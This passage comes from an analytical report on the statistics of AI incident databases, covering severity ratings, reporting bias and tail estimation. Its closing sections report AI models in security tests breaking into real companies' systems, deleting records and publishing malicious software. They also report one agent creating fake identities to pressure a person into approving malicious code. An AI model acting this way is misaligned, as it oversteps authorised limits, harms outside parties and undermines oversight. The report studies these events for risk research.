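### The main records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. The database held 6,173 documents in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). They covered just under 1,500 incidents, an average of about four documents each. Atherton counts 148 new incidents from May to July.

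The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system helped to harm, or nearly harm, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near-harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also leave out studies that find a pattern of harm, such as discrimination, without identifying particular events.

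The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor through an expert group. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be damage to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of rights, including labour and intellectual property rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

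The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news coverage, without requiring submissions. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, summarize it and rate its severity. The monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,660 in early December, which implies about 25 new entries a day. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day from May to July.

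Part of that gap comes from the monitor's lower bar for inclusion. The model classified one report of job losses as an incident even though its explanation on the OECD page describes the information as "unverified and anonymous". Another entry concerns a law professor whose lecture notes Claude accidentally deleted.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection that covers controversies as well as incidents, so it is broader than a list of harmful events. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put its size at over 4,500 reports and kept about 2,700 that described specific events in enough detail to match against other reports. They kept about 3,400 of 5,000 reports from the AI Incident Database.

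The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each incident in several ways, including by cause and type of harm. It adds no events of its own. An export from 10 June 2026 contains 1,498 incidents. MIT says that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers.

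Databases can differ widely in how many incidents they record on the same subject. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children and removed duplicates. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A rate estimated from only one of these sources could be many times higher or lower than a rate estimated from another.

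### How many incidents is one outage?

On 19 July 2026, ChatGPT stopped working properly for users in several parts of the world. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) mentions more than 250 complaints about slow responses and error messages. The outage has an entry because the monitor's language model classified it as meeting the OECD's definition.

The same outage would not count under the AI Incident Database's rules. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary outages, even if thousands of people report them, unless there is evidence of a serious consequence such as interrupted emergency care or a material financial loss. The MIT tracker would also leave it out, because it classifies only what the AI Incident Database has accepted.

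Suppose the outage had also delayed ambulances in one country and cost a company money in another. The AI Incident Database's editors could then file two incidents, because they usually prefer separate entries when different victims or countries are independently documented. They could add a third for the whole outage, since their rules allow an entry for a broad episode alongside entries for its parts. Atherton lists four similar deepfake videos in Croatia as four incidents, numbered 1456 to 1459.

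The OECD monitor could also produce extra entries, because it adds articles to an existing entry for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so coverage of a lawsuit over the outage a month later might become a second entry. This problem probably affects the largest events most, because journalists write about them for months. Duplicates of large events would make the tail look heavier than it is, so an analyst would have to remove them before fitting the tail.

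### Why a rating cannot be extrapolated

To fit a tail, an analyst also needs to know the size of each event, but the form that the AI Incident Database's editors fill in has no field for deaths, money or severity. The MIT tracker does rate severity, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes how. In the June export, each incident is rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. The five material kinds are physical injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to privacy, civil rights or democracy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, so each incident has 30 ratings.

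These ratings are ordinal, meaning they only put incidents in order. In 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one report reproduced in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. The incident is rated 2 for direct physical harm. The Lion Air crash of the same year, in which an automated system repeatedly pushed an airliner's nose down and 189 people died, is rated 4. Only one level remains for everything worse, from a somewhat deadlier accident to human extinction.

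Extrapolation depends on how much more harm each level represents, which the ratings don't measure. Suppose that incidents rated at least 4 are five times rarer than those rated at least 3, and that incidents rated 5 are five times rarer again. If each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, α is 1.7, and an event 1,000 times as large is 125 times rarer. If each level means only three times as much harm, α is about 2.5, and such an event is about 25,000 times rarer. Deaths and dollars avoid this ambiguity because they show directly how many times larger one event is than another.

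Ratings are also hard to compare across the ten kinds of harm, because the scale doesn't make a 4 for privacy equivalent to a 4 for physical harm. An analyst could use each incident's highest rating, but the resulting distribution would mix leaked records with plane crashes.

### Measuring concentration instead

Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the rating levels, without assigning distances between the levels. They adapt the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed, and the Gini index, which summarises that inequality in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several variables at once. For each kind of harm, they calculate the index from the number of incidents at each of the five positive levels, counted separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

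Environmental harm had the highest score, 0.461, and malicious content had the lowest, 0.359. A high score does not mean severe harm. The formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same rating throughout, and the environmental harm score is almost exactly that because nearly all incidents have the lowest positive rating for it.

The same study includes a simpler score that rises as more incidents receive high ratings. For direct harm, malicious content ranks first on that score and environmental harm last. This order is the reverse of the order by concentration, except that two neighbouring categories are out of place. Giudici and colleagues accept that concentration does not indicate greater severity, but still suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer attention. That suggestion is hard to justify if the concentration comes from incidents with negligible harm.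 Neither score can be used to estimate the chance of an event beyond the top of the scale.

### When the rating measures something else

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025. Of these, 72 (96%) were in the two lowest severity categories, with 33 rated negligible and 39 minor. Three were rated substantial and none severe.

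The incidents included at least two well-known fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018. Neither is among the three incidents rated substantial, though one of those three concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its software could do. This is because the rating describes impact on national security, which Abraham and colleagues used as a stand-in for severity. They acknowledge that the rating doesn't capture physical harm.

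They looked for a trend by giving the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. The number of incidents per month was flat, but the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). The three substantial incidents account for a sixth of the total weight, so the rise depends heavily on those three ratings and on the choice of 10 as their weight.

Abraham and colleagues recommend an established crash scale such as KABCO, which runs from property damage to death. Such a scale would at least rank fatal crashes highest. But KABCO is also ordinal, and it gives a crash that kills one person the same letter as one that kills 50.

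### A power law for news coverage

One AI incident dataset, RiskNet, has a published power law. Zhang and colleagues built it from hundreds of millions of English and Chinese news records and the reports in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to pick out 264,776 reports of specific events, then grouped the reports that seemed to describe the same event. This produced 54,386 clusters, with an average of 4.87 reports each. About 30% of the clusters contained only one report, and the largest contained 151. The power law for the tail of the cluster sizes had an exponent (α) of about 2.53.

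A cluster's size is the number of reports about an incident, so the power law describes how much attention incidents receive rather than how much harm they cause. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists 16 reports on one incident, in which a Claude model broke into a company's systems during a security test. That is about four times the database's average, and the count reflects both how newsworthy the break-in was and how much damage it did. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise treats the monitor's data as evidence about shifts in media coverage.

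Even if coverage rose reliably with harm, the exponent for reports could not be used for deaths. Suppose that an event with 100 times as many deaths got only ten times as many reports. The tail exponent, α − 1, would then be half as large for deaths as for reports, so α would be about 1.77 instead of 2.53. An event with 1,000 times as many deaths would be about 200 times rarer, but using the exponent for reports would make it seem 39,000 times rarer.

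The exponent may not be accurate for attention either, because it depends on how the reports are grouped. When Zhang and colleagues tried a looser rule, which put two reports in the same cluster if a chain of similar reports connected them, they got one cluster of more than 260,000 reports. Their final rule requires every report in a cluster to match every other. On a test set with 351 known incidents, their method produced 476 clusters, so it tends to split events. If it splits widely reported events more often than others, the estimate of α will be too high. The method also compares each report with only its 150 closest matches on each of two measures of similarity. The largest cluster has 151 reports, one more than that limit, so the limit may have cut off the tail.

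### What a usable dataset would contain

Fitting a tail to AI incidents would require at least the fields in this table.

| Field | Why the analyst needs it | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier per event, with links between an event and its parts | To avoid counting the same harm twice | AI Incident Database |
| Date of the harm, and date of entry | To estimate the rate and detect late additions | AI Incident Database |
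| Deaths and injuries, counted separately | To measure physical severity | Reports attached to the AI Incident Database |
| Financial loss, with currency and year | To measure financial severity | Some attached reports, but no standard field |
| Number of people affected, and how | To measure the scale of other harms | MIT tracker |
| The AI system's role in the harm | To exclude harm that would have happened anyway | AI Incident Database |
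| Type of system and type of harm | To fit different processes separately | MIT tracker |
| Amount of use | To turn counts into rates | Mostly company data |

Each number should have a low and a high estimate, as in Cirillo and Taleb's work on wars. According to one headline about the bear repellent accident, 54 workers were treated, while according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. Both can be correct, but an analyst who records whichever figure comes first will mix two definitions of a victim. The dataset also has to distinguish zero from unknown. In an older set of annotations for 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 44 were marked "unclear/unknown" for whether harm had occurred or had only been a near miss.

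Severity figures also need updating as more becomes known. The OECD monitor's models assign a severity rating when they add an event, usually within days, but a death toll or financial loss may take months to establish.

The AI Incident Database comes closest to providing usable data on deaths. Its editors group reports by event and keep the full text, so researchers could extract death tolls and check them against the sources. Reading the documents for about 1,600 incidents would be slow but feasible, since Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 by hand. Reports that companies must file by law could supplement press coverage in some industries, such as self-driving cars.

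The MIT tracker comes closest to counting victims because, as Giudici and colleagues mention, its export includes fields for the number of people harmed. Anyone fitting a tail distribution to those numbers would still need to separate kinds of harm. Otherwise, the 8,000 users whom Discord reportedly banned by mistake would count as a larger event than the Lion Air crash. Some entries also combine thousands of separate harms, and many harms never enter the database.

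None of these records has a ready-made variable for financial losses, but there may be enough incidents to create one. In the MIT export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, so up to 332 have a higher rating. Clauset and colleagues' minimum for a reliable fit is about 50 events above the threshold. Researchers could reach that number if the reports gave losses for a sixth of the 332 and all those losses were above the threshold. Ten incidents have the top rating of 5, and their losses would most influence the estimate of α.

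## Reporting bias and unknown exposure

Even if every entry in the AI Incident Database had a death toll, the database would still omit unreported harms. The reporting probability, the chance that an event enters the record, varies greatly between kinds of harm. If it also rises with severity, it distorts the estimate of α.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm (detection), recognise that an AI system failed (attribution), and make a record that survives (recording). The record has to reach someone who reports it (disclosure), a database has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition (scope). The probabilities multiply, so an event with a 70% chance of passing each filter has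 a 12% chance of passing all six.

One of their examples of a harm that usually goes unrecorded involves a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. A rejected applicant may not know that a model made the decision, and can't see that the neighbours were rejected too. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. If a researcher found the pattern years later, the AI Incident Database might still leave it out, because its editors exclude studies that don't identify specific events.

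A fatal crash involving a self-driving car easily passes all six filters, as does a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach a court fall in between.

Companies know the most about their own failures, but they have a reason not to document them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a company that documents the harms its AI causes may have to hand those documents to people who sue it. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports instead. New laws require some companies to report serious incidents to regulators, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the laws of the European Union, California and New York don't require anyone to publish the reports.

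The databases rely mostly on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that this over-represents large, English-speaking companies. Jiao and colleagues add that slow harms to children, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event to report. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that one prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure even of press attention.

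### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues compared the record with an outside estimate of how often one kind of harm occurs each year. The harm was a conversation in which an American user sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate the number of harms in each matching entry. The model found two matches in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025, which it estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

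Almost all of that increase comes from two entries. Of the 12 matches in 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composites, entries that summarise many harms. One composite was a warning from the American Psychological Association about the chatbot platform Character.AI. The two behind the increase were a statement from OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Anyone who fitted a tail to the 12 sizes would treat the statement and the review as the two largest accidents of the year.

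The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composites, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

For the outside estimate, they started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this to an estimate of all American chatbot users and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbots responded badly, which gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

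These figures are probably too high, because OpenAI tested especially challenging conversations and chatbots are likely to do better on ordinary ones. But even if the figure for 2025 is 100 times too high, the six individual cases in the database represent fewer than one in 6,000 harmful conversations. Most of the conversations that enter the record ended in a death or serious injury, so the probability of reporting rises steeply with severity.

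### The effect on a fitted tail

Suppose that the true sizes of events follow a power law with density exponent α, and that the reporting probability grows as size to the power γ (gamma). The density of recorded events is the true density multiplied by the reporting probability, then rescaled so that it adds up to one. *Earthquake magnitude dependence* (2026) uses the same formula for earthquakes, where instruments miss many of the small ones. For a power law, the multiplication gives

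x^−α × x^γ = x^−(α − γ)

The record therefore also follows a power law, but with exponent α − γ. It would pass the same statistical tests as a complete record, and γ could not be estimated from the record alone.

With α = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, the recorded exponent is 2. The true share of events at least 1,000 times x_min is 1,000^−1.5, or about 1 in 32,000. The share estimated from the record is 1,000^−1, or 1 in 1,000, which is about 32 times too high.

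If the reporting probability is the same for every size, γ is zero and only the rate λ is too low. If it rises with size, the record still understates λ, which partly offsets the error in α when estimating the yearly rate of catastrophes. Correcting only λ can therefore make the estimate much worse. Suppose that α is 2.5, γ is 0.5, and reporters catch one in ten events at x_min, and therefore every event from 100 times x_min upwards. The record then contains about 15% of all events, and a power law fitted to it overstates the yearly rate of events 1,000 times x_min by a factor of about four. If the analyst corrects λ for the missing 85% but leaves α unchanged, the factor rises to about 28.

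*Earthquake magnitude dependence* shows that if the chance of detection never falls as size increases, missed events can only make large events look relatively more common than they are. That condition is plausible for deaths in sudden accidents, but less so when severity is the number of people affected. A credit model that slightly harms a million people may be less likely to be recorded than a chatbot that insults one person. If larger events are less likely to be recorded, γ is negative and the fitted tail is too thin.

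### A reporting curve from Iraq

Measuring γ requires a second record that doesn't depend on the press. WikiLeaks provided one for the Iraq War when it released the US military's logs of violent incidents. Iraq Body Count, which counts civilian deaths largely from press reports, checked how many incidents in a sample of the logs it had already listed. Its *Iraq War Logs* (2010) gives these results for civilian deaths.

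| Deaths in the incident | Incidents in the military logs | Share already listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,721 | 28.5% |
| 2–3 | 6,514 | 36% |
| 4–9 | 2,096 | 67% |
| 10–19 | 439 | 91% |
| 20 or more | 239 | 98.3% |

In *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (2013), Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts made their own comparison and found likely matches for 17.4% of incidents that killed one person and 94.1% of those that killed at least 20. Between one death and 20, the first comparison corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.4 and this one to roughly 0.6.

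The table also shows how much this would affect extrapolation. In the military logs, incidents with at least 20 deaths are about 142 times rarer than incidents of all sizes, which implies an α of about 2.65. Among the incidents that Iraq Body Count had listed, they are only about 49 times rarer, which implies an α of about 2.3. Someone extrapolating from only the press-based list would overstate the share of incidents with at least 1,000 deaths by a factor of about 12.

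The simplest remedy is to raise x_min to a size where reporting is nearly complete. Restricted to incidents with at least 10 deaths, the same calculation gives an α of about 2.50 for the logs and 2.43 for the press-based list, so most of the bias disappears. But only about one in 18 of the listed incidents is that large, and the standard error of α rises from about 0.01 to 0.06. Keeping the same fraction of the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,600 incidents would leave about 90, even if all of them had a death toll.

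Seismologists also commonly separate the complete part of an earthquake catalogue from the incomplete part, according to *Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness* (2025). The paper describes an alternative that keeps the small earthquakes and estimates a detection curve along with the size distribution. In one version, the curve's parameters are the magnitude at which instruments detect half of earthquakes and the width of the transition from partial to complete detection. This method uses more of the data, but its result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the curve is itself a power law, the data can determine only α − γ.

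Iraq Body Count's list also combined separate events into single entries, much like the composites in AI databases. It contained one entry for 35 bodies found around Baghdad in one day, while the military logs recorded each discovery separately. Among incidents with one death, the list included 73.5% of the deaths but only 28.5% of the incidents. A combined entry removes many small events from the record and adds a large one, and both changes make the tail look heavier.

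The military logs were also incomplete, with no match for about 27,000 deaths on Iraq Body Count's list. The percentages in the table are therefore not true reporting probabilities, and if both records missed the same killings with few deaths, the real curve is steeper.

AI incidents are also difficult to attribute, a problem the Iraqi data don't have. Newspapers in most countries will report an accident that kills 20 people, but their reporters may never learn that an AI system contributed to it. Records of AI incidents could therefore be incomplete even for accidents large enough that all of them are reported.

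### Incidents per mile, message or dollar

A raw count of incidents depends on how likely incidents are to be reported, how much the systems are used and how much harm each use causes. Self-driving cars offer the best chance of separating these factors. US law requires companies to report certain crashes, and regulators recorded 537 such crashes that involved injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. But the 2025 mileage is partly a guess, because they scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry's mileage. With only one of those estimates, the fall would be about 20% or 54%, depending on which is used.

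No one publishes an equivalent of mileage for chatbots and AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, combined several public series into an index of incidents and an index of usage, with both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or other advanced AI
- OpenAI's figures on content it removed, reported to a child-protection centre or received complaints about
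- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits about generative and other advanced AI.

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending gets double weight.

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by just over 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two of the nine series left out, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so its incident index used only company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

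The 44 versions share most of their data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 44 separate studies would be. Only one of the comparisons uses incident and usage data from the same company, and it shows a far smaller improvement than the others. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

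Cristian Trout and coauthors also warn that three yearly data points can't establish a statistically significant trend, and that the incident index mixes real harms with unproven allegations and misuse that companies blocked. Failures inside businesses mostly stay private. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and so has a commercial interest in how risky they appear.

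The ratio's main limitation for estimating catastrophe is that it doesn't measure how losses are distributed. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and compare a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025. If the tail exponent α fell by just 0.24, events at least 1,000 times x_min would make up about five times as large a share of incidents, which would cancel the whole fall in incidents per unit of usage. An analyst could easily miss that change, because with 50 events from each period and an α near 2.5, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates would be about 0.3.

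The yearly chance of a catastrophe also depends on the total number of incidents, regardless of how much usage produced them. If the incident index is right and α has stayed the same, that chance nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, even though each use of AI became safer.

Forecasts that extend raw counts don't separate reporting, usage and harm. One such forecast fits a growth curve, whose growth rate changes in 2021, to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. It projects 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, or growth of about 43% to 62% a year. If usage grew more than 11-fold by then, even the higher projection would mean fewer recorded incidents per use. The forecasters acknowledge that they are predicting recorded incidents, and that one person compiled about half of the reports. Their projection therefore depends partly on how much time a few contributors will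 spend searching for incidents.

### Estimating the missing events from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many events are missing from every list. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the overlap between two databases takes the place of the marked animals caught again. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 in total, of which 560 are in neither database.

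This works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. Suppose that the press covers only 500 of the 1,000 incidents and that both databases depend entirely on the press. The expected overlap would then be 120 incidents instead of 60, and the estimate would be 200 × 300 / 120 = 500, which leaves out the 500 incidents that the press didn't cover.

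Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If the two databases share 60 incidents but the researcher recognises only 30 of them, the estimate doubles to 2,000. Separate databases number their incidents independently, so researchers have to match them by description. In the RiskNet study, this tended to split single incidents into several.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture–recapture to estimate from several incomplete logs how many actions AI agents had taken, in cases where the true number was known. In a test with real data loss, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. When he simulated losses that were a fifth higher for actions that one of the three records could never show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were barely wider, so the results gave no sign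 of the failure. Inexact matching also made the intervals less reliable. In one environment, they contained the true number 95% of the time when he matched actions by exact identifiers, but 40% of the time when he matched them by what they did.

Even an accurate total would correct only λ. Correcting α would require a separate estimate of the total for each range of severity, with enough large incidents in both databases to measure their overlap. It would also require a source that doesn't rely on the same journalists. Court filings, hospital records or insurance claims might be such a source for some harms.

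### Bounds and trends

Another approach is to calculate how far missing incidents could shift an estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski that gives a range instead of a single figure, and the range widens as more incidents go unreported. Suppose that 2% of recorded incidents exceed some size and that the record misses 90% of all incidents. The true share could then be anywhere from 0.2%, if all the missing incidents are smaller than that size, to 90.2%, if they are all larger.

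That range is too wide to be useful for a rare catastrophe, but it narrows considerably if we assume that missing incidents are no more likely to be large than recorded ones. The true share then lies between 0.2% and 2%. This assumption is reasonable for deaths in accidents but doubtful for diffuse harms, for the reasons given earlier. It also applies only to incident sizes in the record, so extrapolating beyond them adds further error.

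The paper also suggests the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a difference between two groups. If highly automated systems caused harm three times as often as others, a factor such as the riskiness of their tasks would have to be associated with both automation and harm by a ratio of at least 5.4 to account for the whole difference. The E-value helps assess whether automation causes harm, but it doesn't correct an estimate of the tail for events missing from the records.

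Mengesha and colleagues prefer to estimate trends rather than levels. If a database records 1% of incidents every year, its counts are far too low, but they grow at the right rate. In the self-harm case, they estimated that harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so harm per relevant conversation fell by almost half. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the usage estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. They left the remaining 32% unclassified.

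The same reasoning applies to the tail. If γ stays constant, a fall in the recorded exponent reflects an equal fall in the true one, even if nobody knows γ. Researchers could therefore detect that severe incidents were becoming relatively more common without knowing how common they are. But γ may well change. If journalists cover fewer minor chatbot errors but continue to cover deaths, γ rises and the tail appears to become heavier even though the systems have not changed. Estimating the return period of a catastrophe also requires knowing the level of α, not just its trend.

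For some harms, even the trend can't be estimated. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and investment scams that use deepfakes. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries on such scams in 2025, while the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest only about 5% of the victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer body. The number of attempts is even harder to estimate, because scammers don't report failed ones.

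## Using AI near-accidents as precursors

Precursor counting requires closely investigated near-accidents, but not a record of severities for fitting the tail of a distribution. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. These events did some harm, so they are incidents, but they could also serve as precursors of something far worse.

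### The break-ins of 2026

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a secret on a fictional company's computers. A testing firm called Irregular ran such exercises for Anthropic, Meta and Google with internet access left open by mistake. Some of the models looked for the secret on the real internet and entered systems unrelated to the test.

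Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Ortutay (2026) reports one at Meta in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
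|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's systems; in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted records | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
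| Anthropic research model | Broke into one company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Meta model | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | Meta was still investigating in August |
| Google Gemini (three runs) | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or exposed passwords | The model stopped after identifying the companies as real |

Anthropic noticed its incidents only in a review that began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had reached had not noticed the incidents either.

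That first account, from July, gave three incidents in six runs. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own, worked together or hidden what they did. Google says that Gemini caused no damage, and it does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

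The explanation determines which future events count as precursors. Closing the internet connection removes most of the risk if the open connection was the cause, but if the cause was recklessness, similar events could begin in other kinds of work. Anthropic has some evidence that the cause was recklessness. It simulated ordinary software jobs that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its environment, and Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs.

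### Adding up the probabilities

Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people, and each row of the table counts as one event. If each of the six events had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.000006, but it would be 0.06 if each had a 1 in 100 chance. These totals differ by a factor of 10,000, although the number of events is the same.

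Counting the events differently has a much smaller effect. Counting runs would give at least 11, while counting causes might give only one, since an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the Gemini incident and those at other companies. Six events with one cause are little better than one event as evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The shared cause does not bias the sum, though, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent.

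The category's boundaries are also unclear. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the internet, and one agent created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the institute's case separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A researcher studying faulty test environments would exclude the case, but one studying reckless agents would probably give it more weight than several of the six.

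Few people would defend an estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of a million deaths for any of these events, but the companies' accounts don't show whether that estimate is too high by a factor of ten or of 100,000. Even with the reactor's design documents, two groups of engineers produced estimates for the Browns Ferry fire that differed by a factor of more than 100.

To turn the sum into a rate, the analyst also has to divide it by exposure. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 test runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Seven runs led to a break-in, or about one in 69 million, which is about 3,000 times lower. Neither rate can be applied to ordinary use. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions that produce this behaviour, such as an impossible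 task or unclear authorisation, arise outside tests.

### An event tree for a break-in

An event tree would replace the single guess with a series of smaller estimates. No agreed tree exists for AI, but a simple one for these events might start with a model that has an open path to outside systems. For a catastrophe to follow, the model has to use that path, the developer's monitors have to fail to detect or stop it, the outside systems' defences have to fail, and the damage has to spread.

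AI researchers can replay the model's own behaviour in an incident, which nuclear engineers can't do with their events. Anthropic restarted three of its transcripts just before a harmful step and measured how often different models held back on the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays of its own incident. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, held back in all replays of that incident, about half of the replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost none of the replays of the research model's incident. Opus 5 would therefore need a different failure rate for each situation, whereas an engineer can use one failure rate for a pump in many event trees.

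Replays can also show when a good outcome was lucky. The research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The nuclear method still assigns the usual probability of failure to a safeguard that worked, so this incident would score almost as high as if the model had continued.

These measurements have limits. Most of the replays covered a single turn and gave each model a history of another model's actions. In a complete simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the true rates are probably lower, because the system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly described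 the situation as fake in some way. The rates also go out of date as companies replace their models.

### Safeguards that fail together

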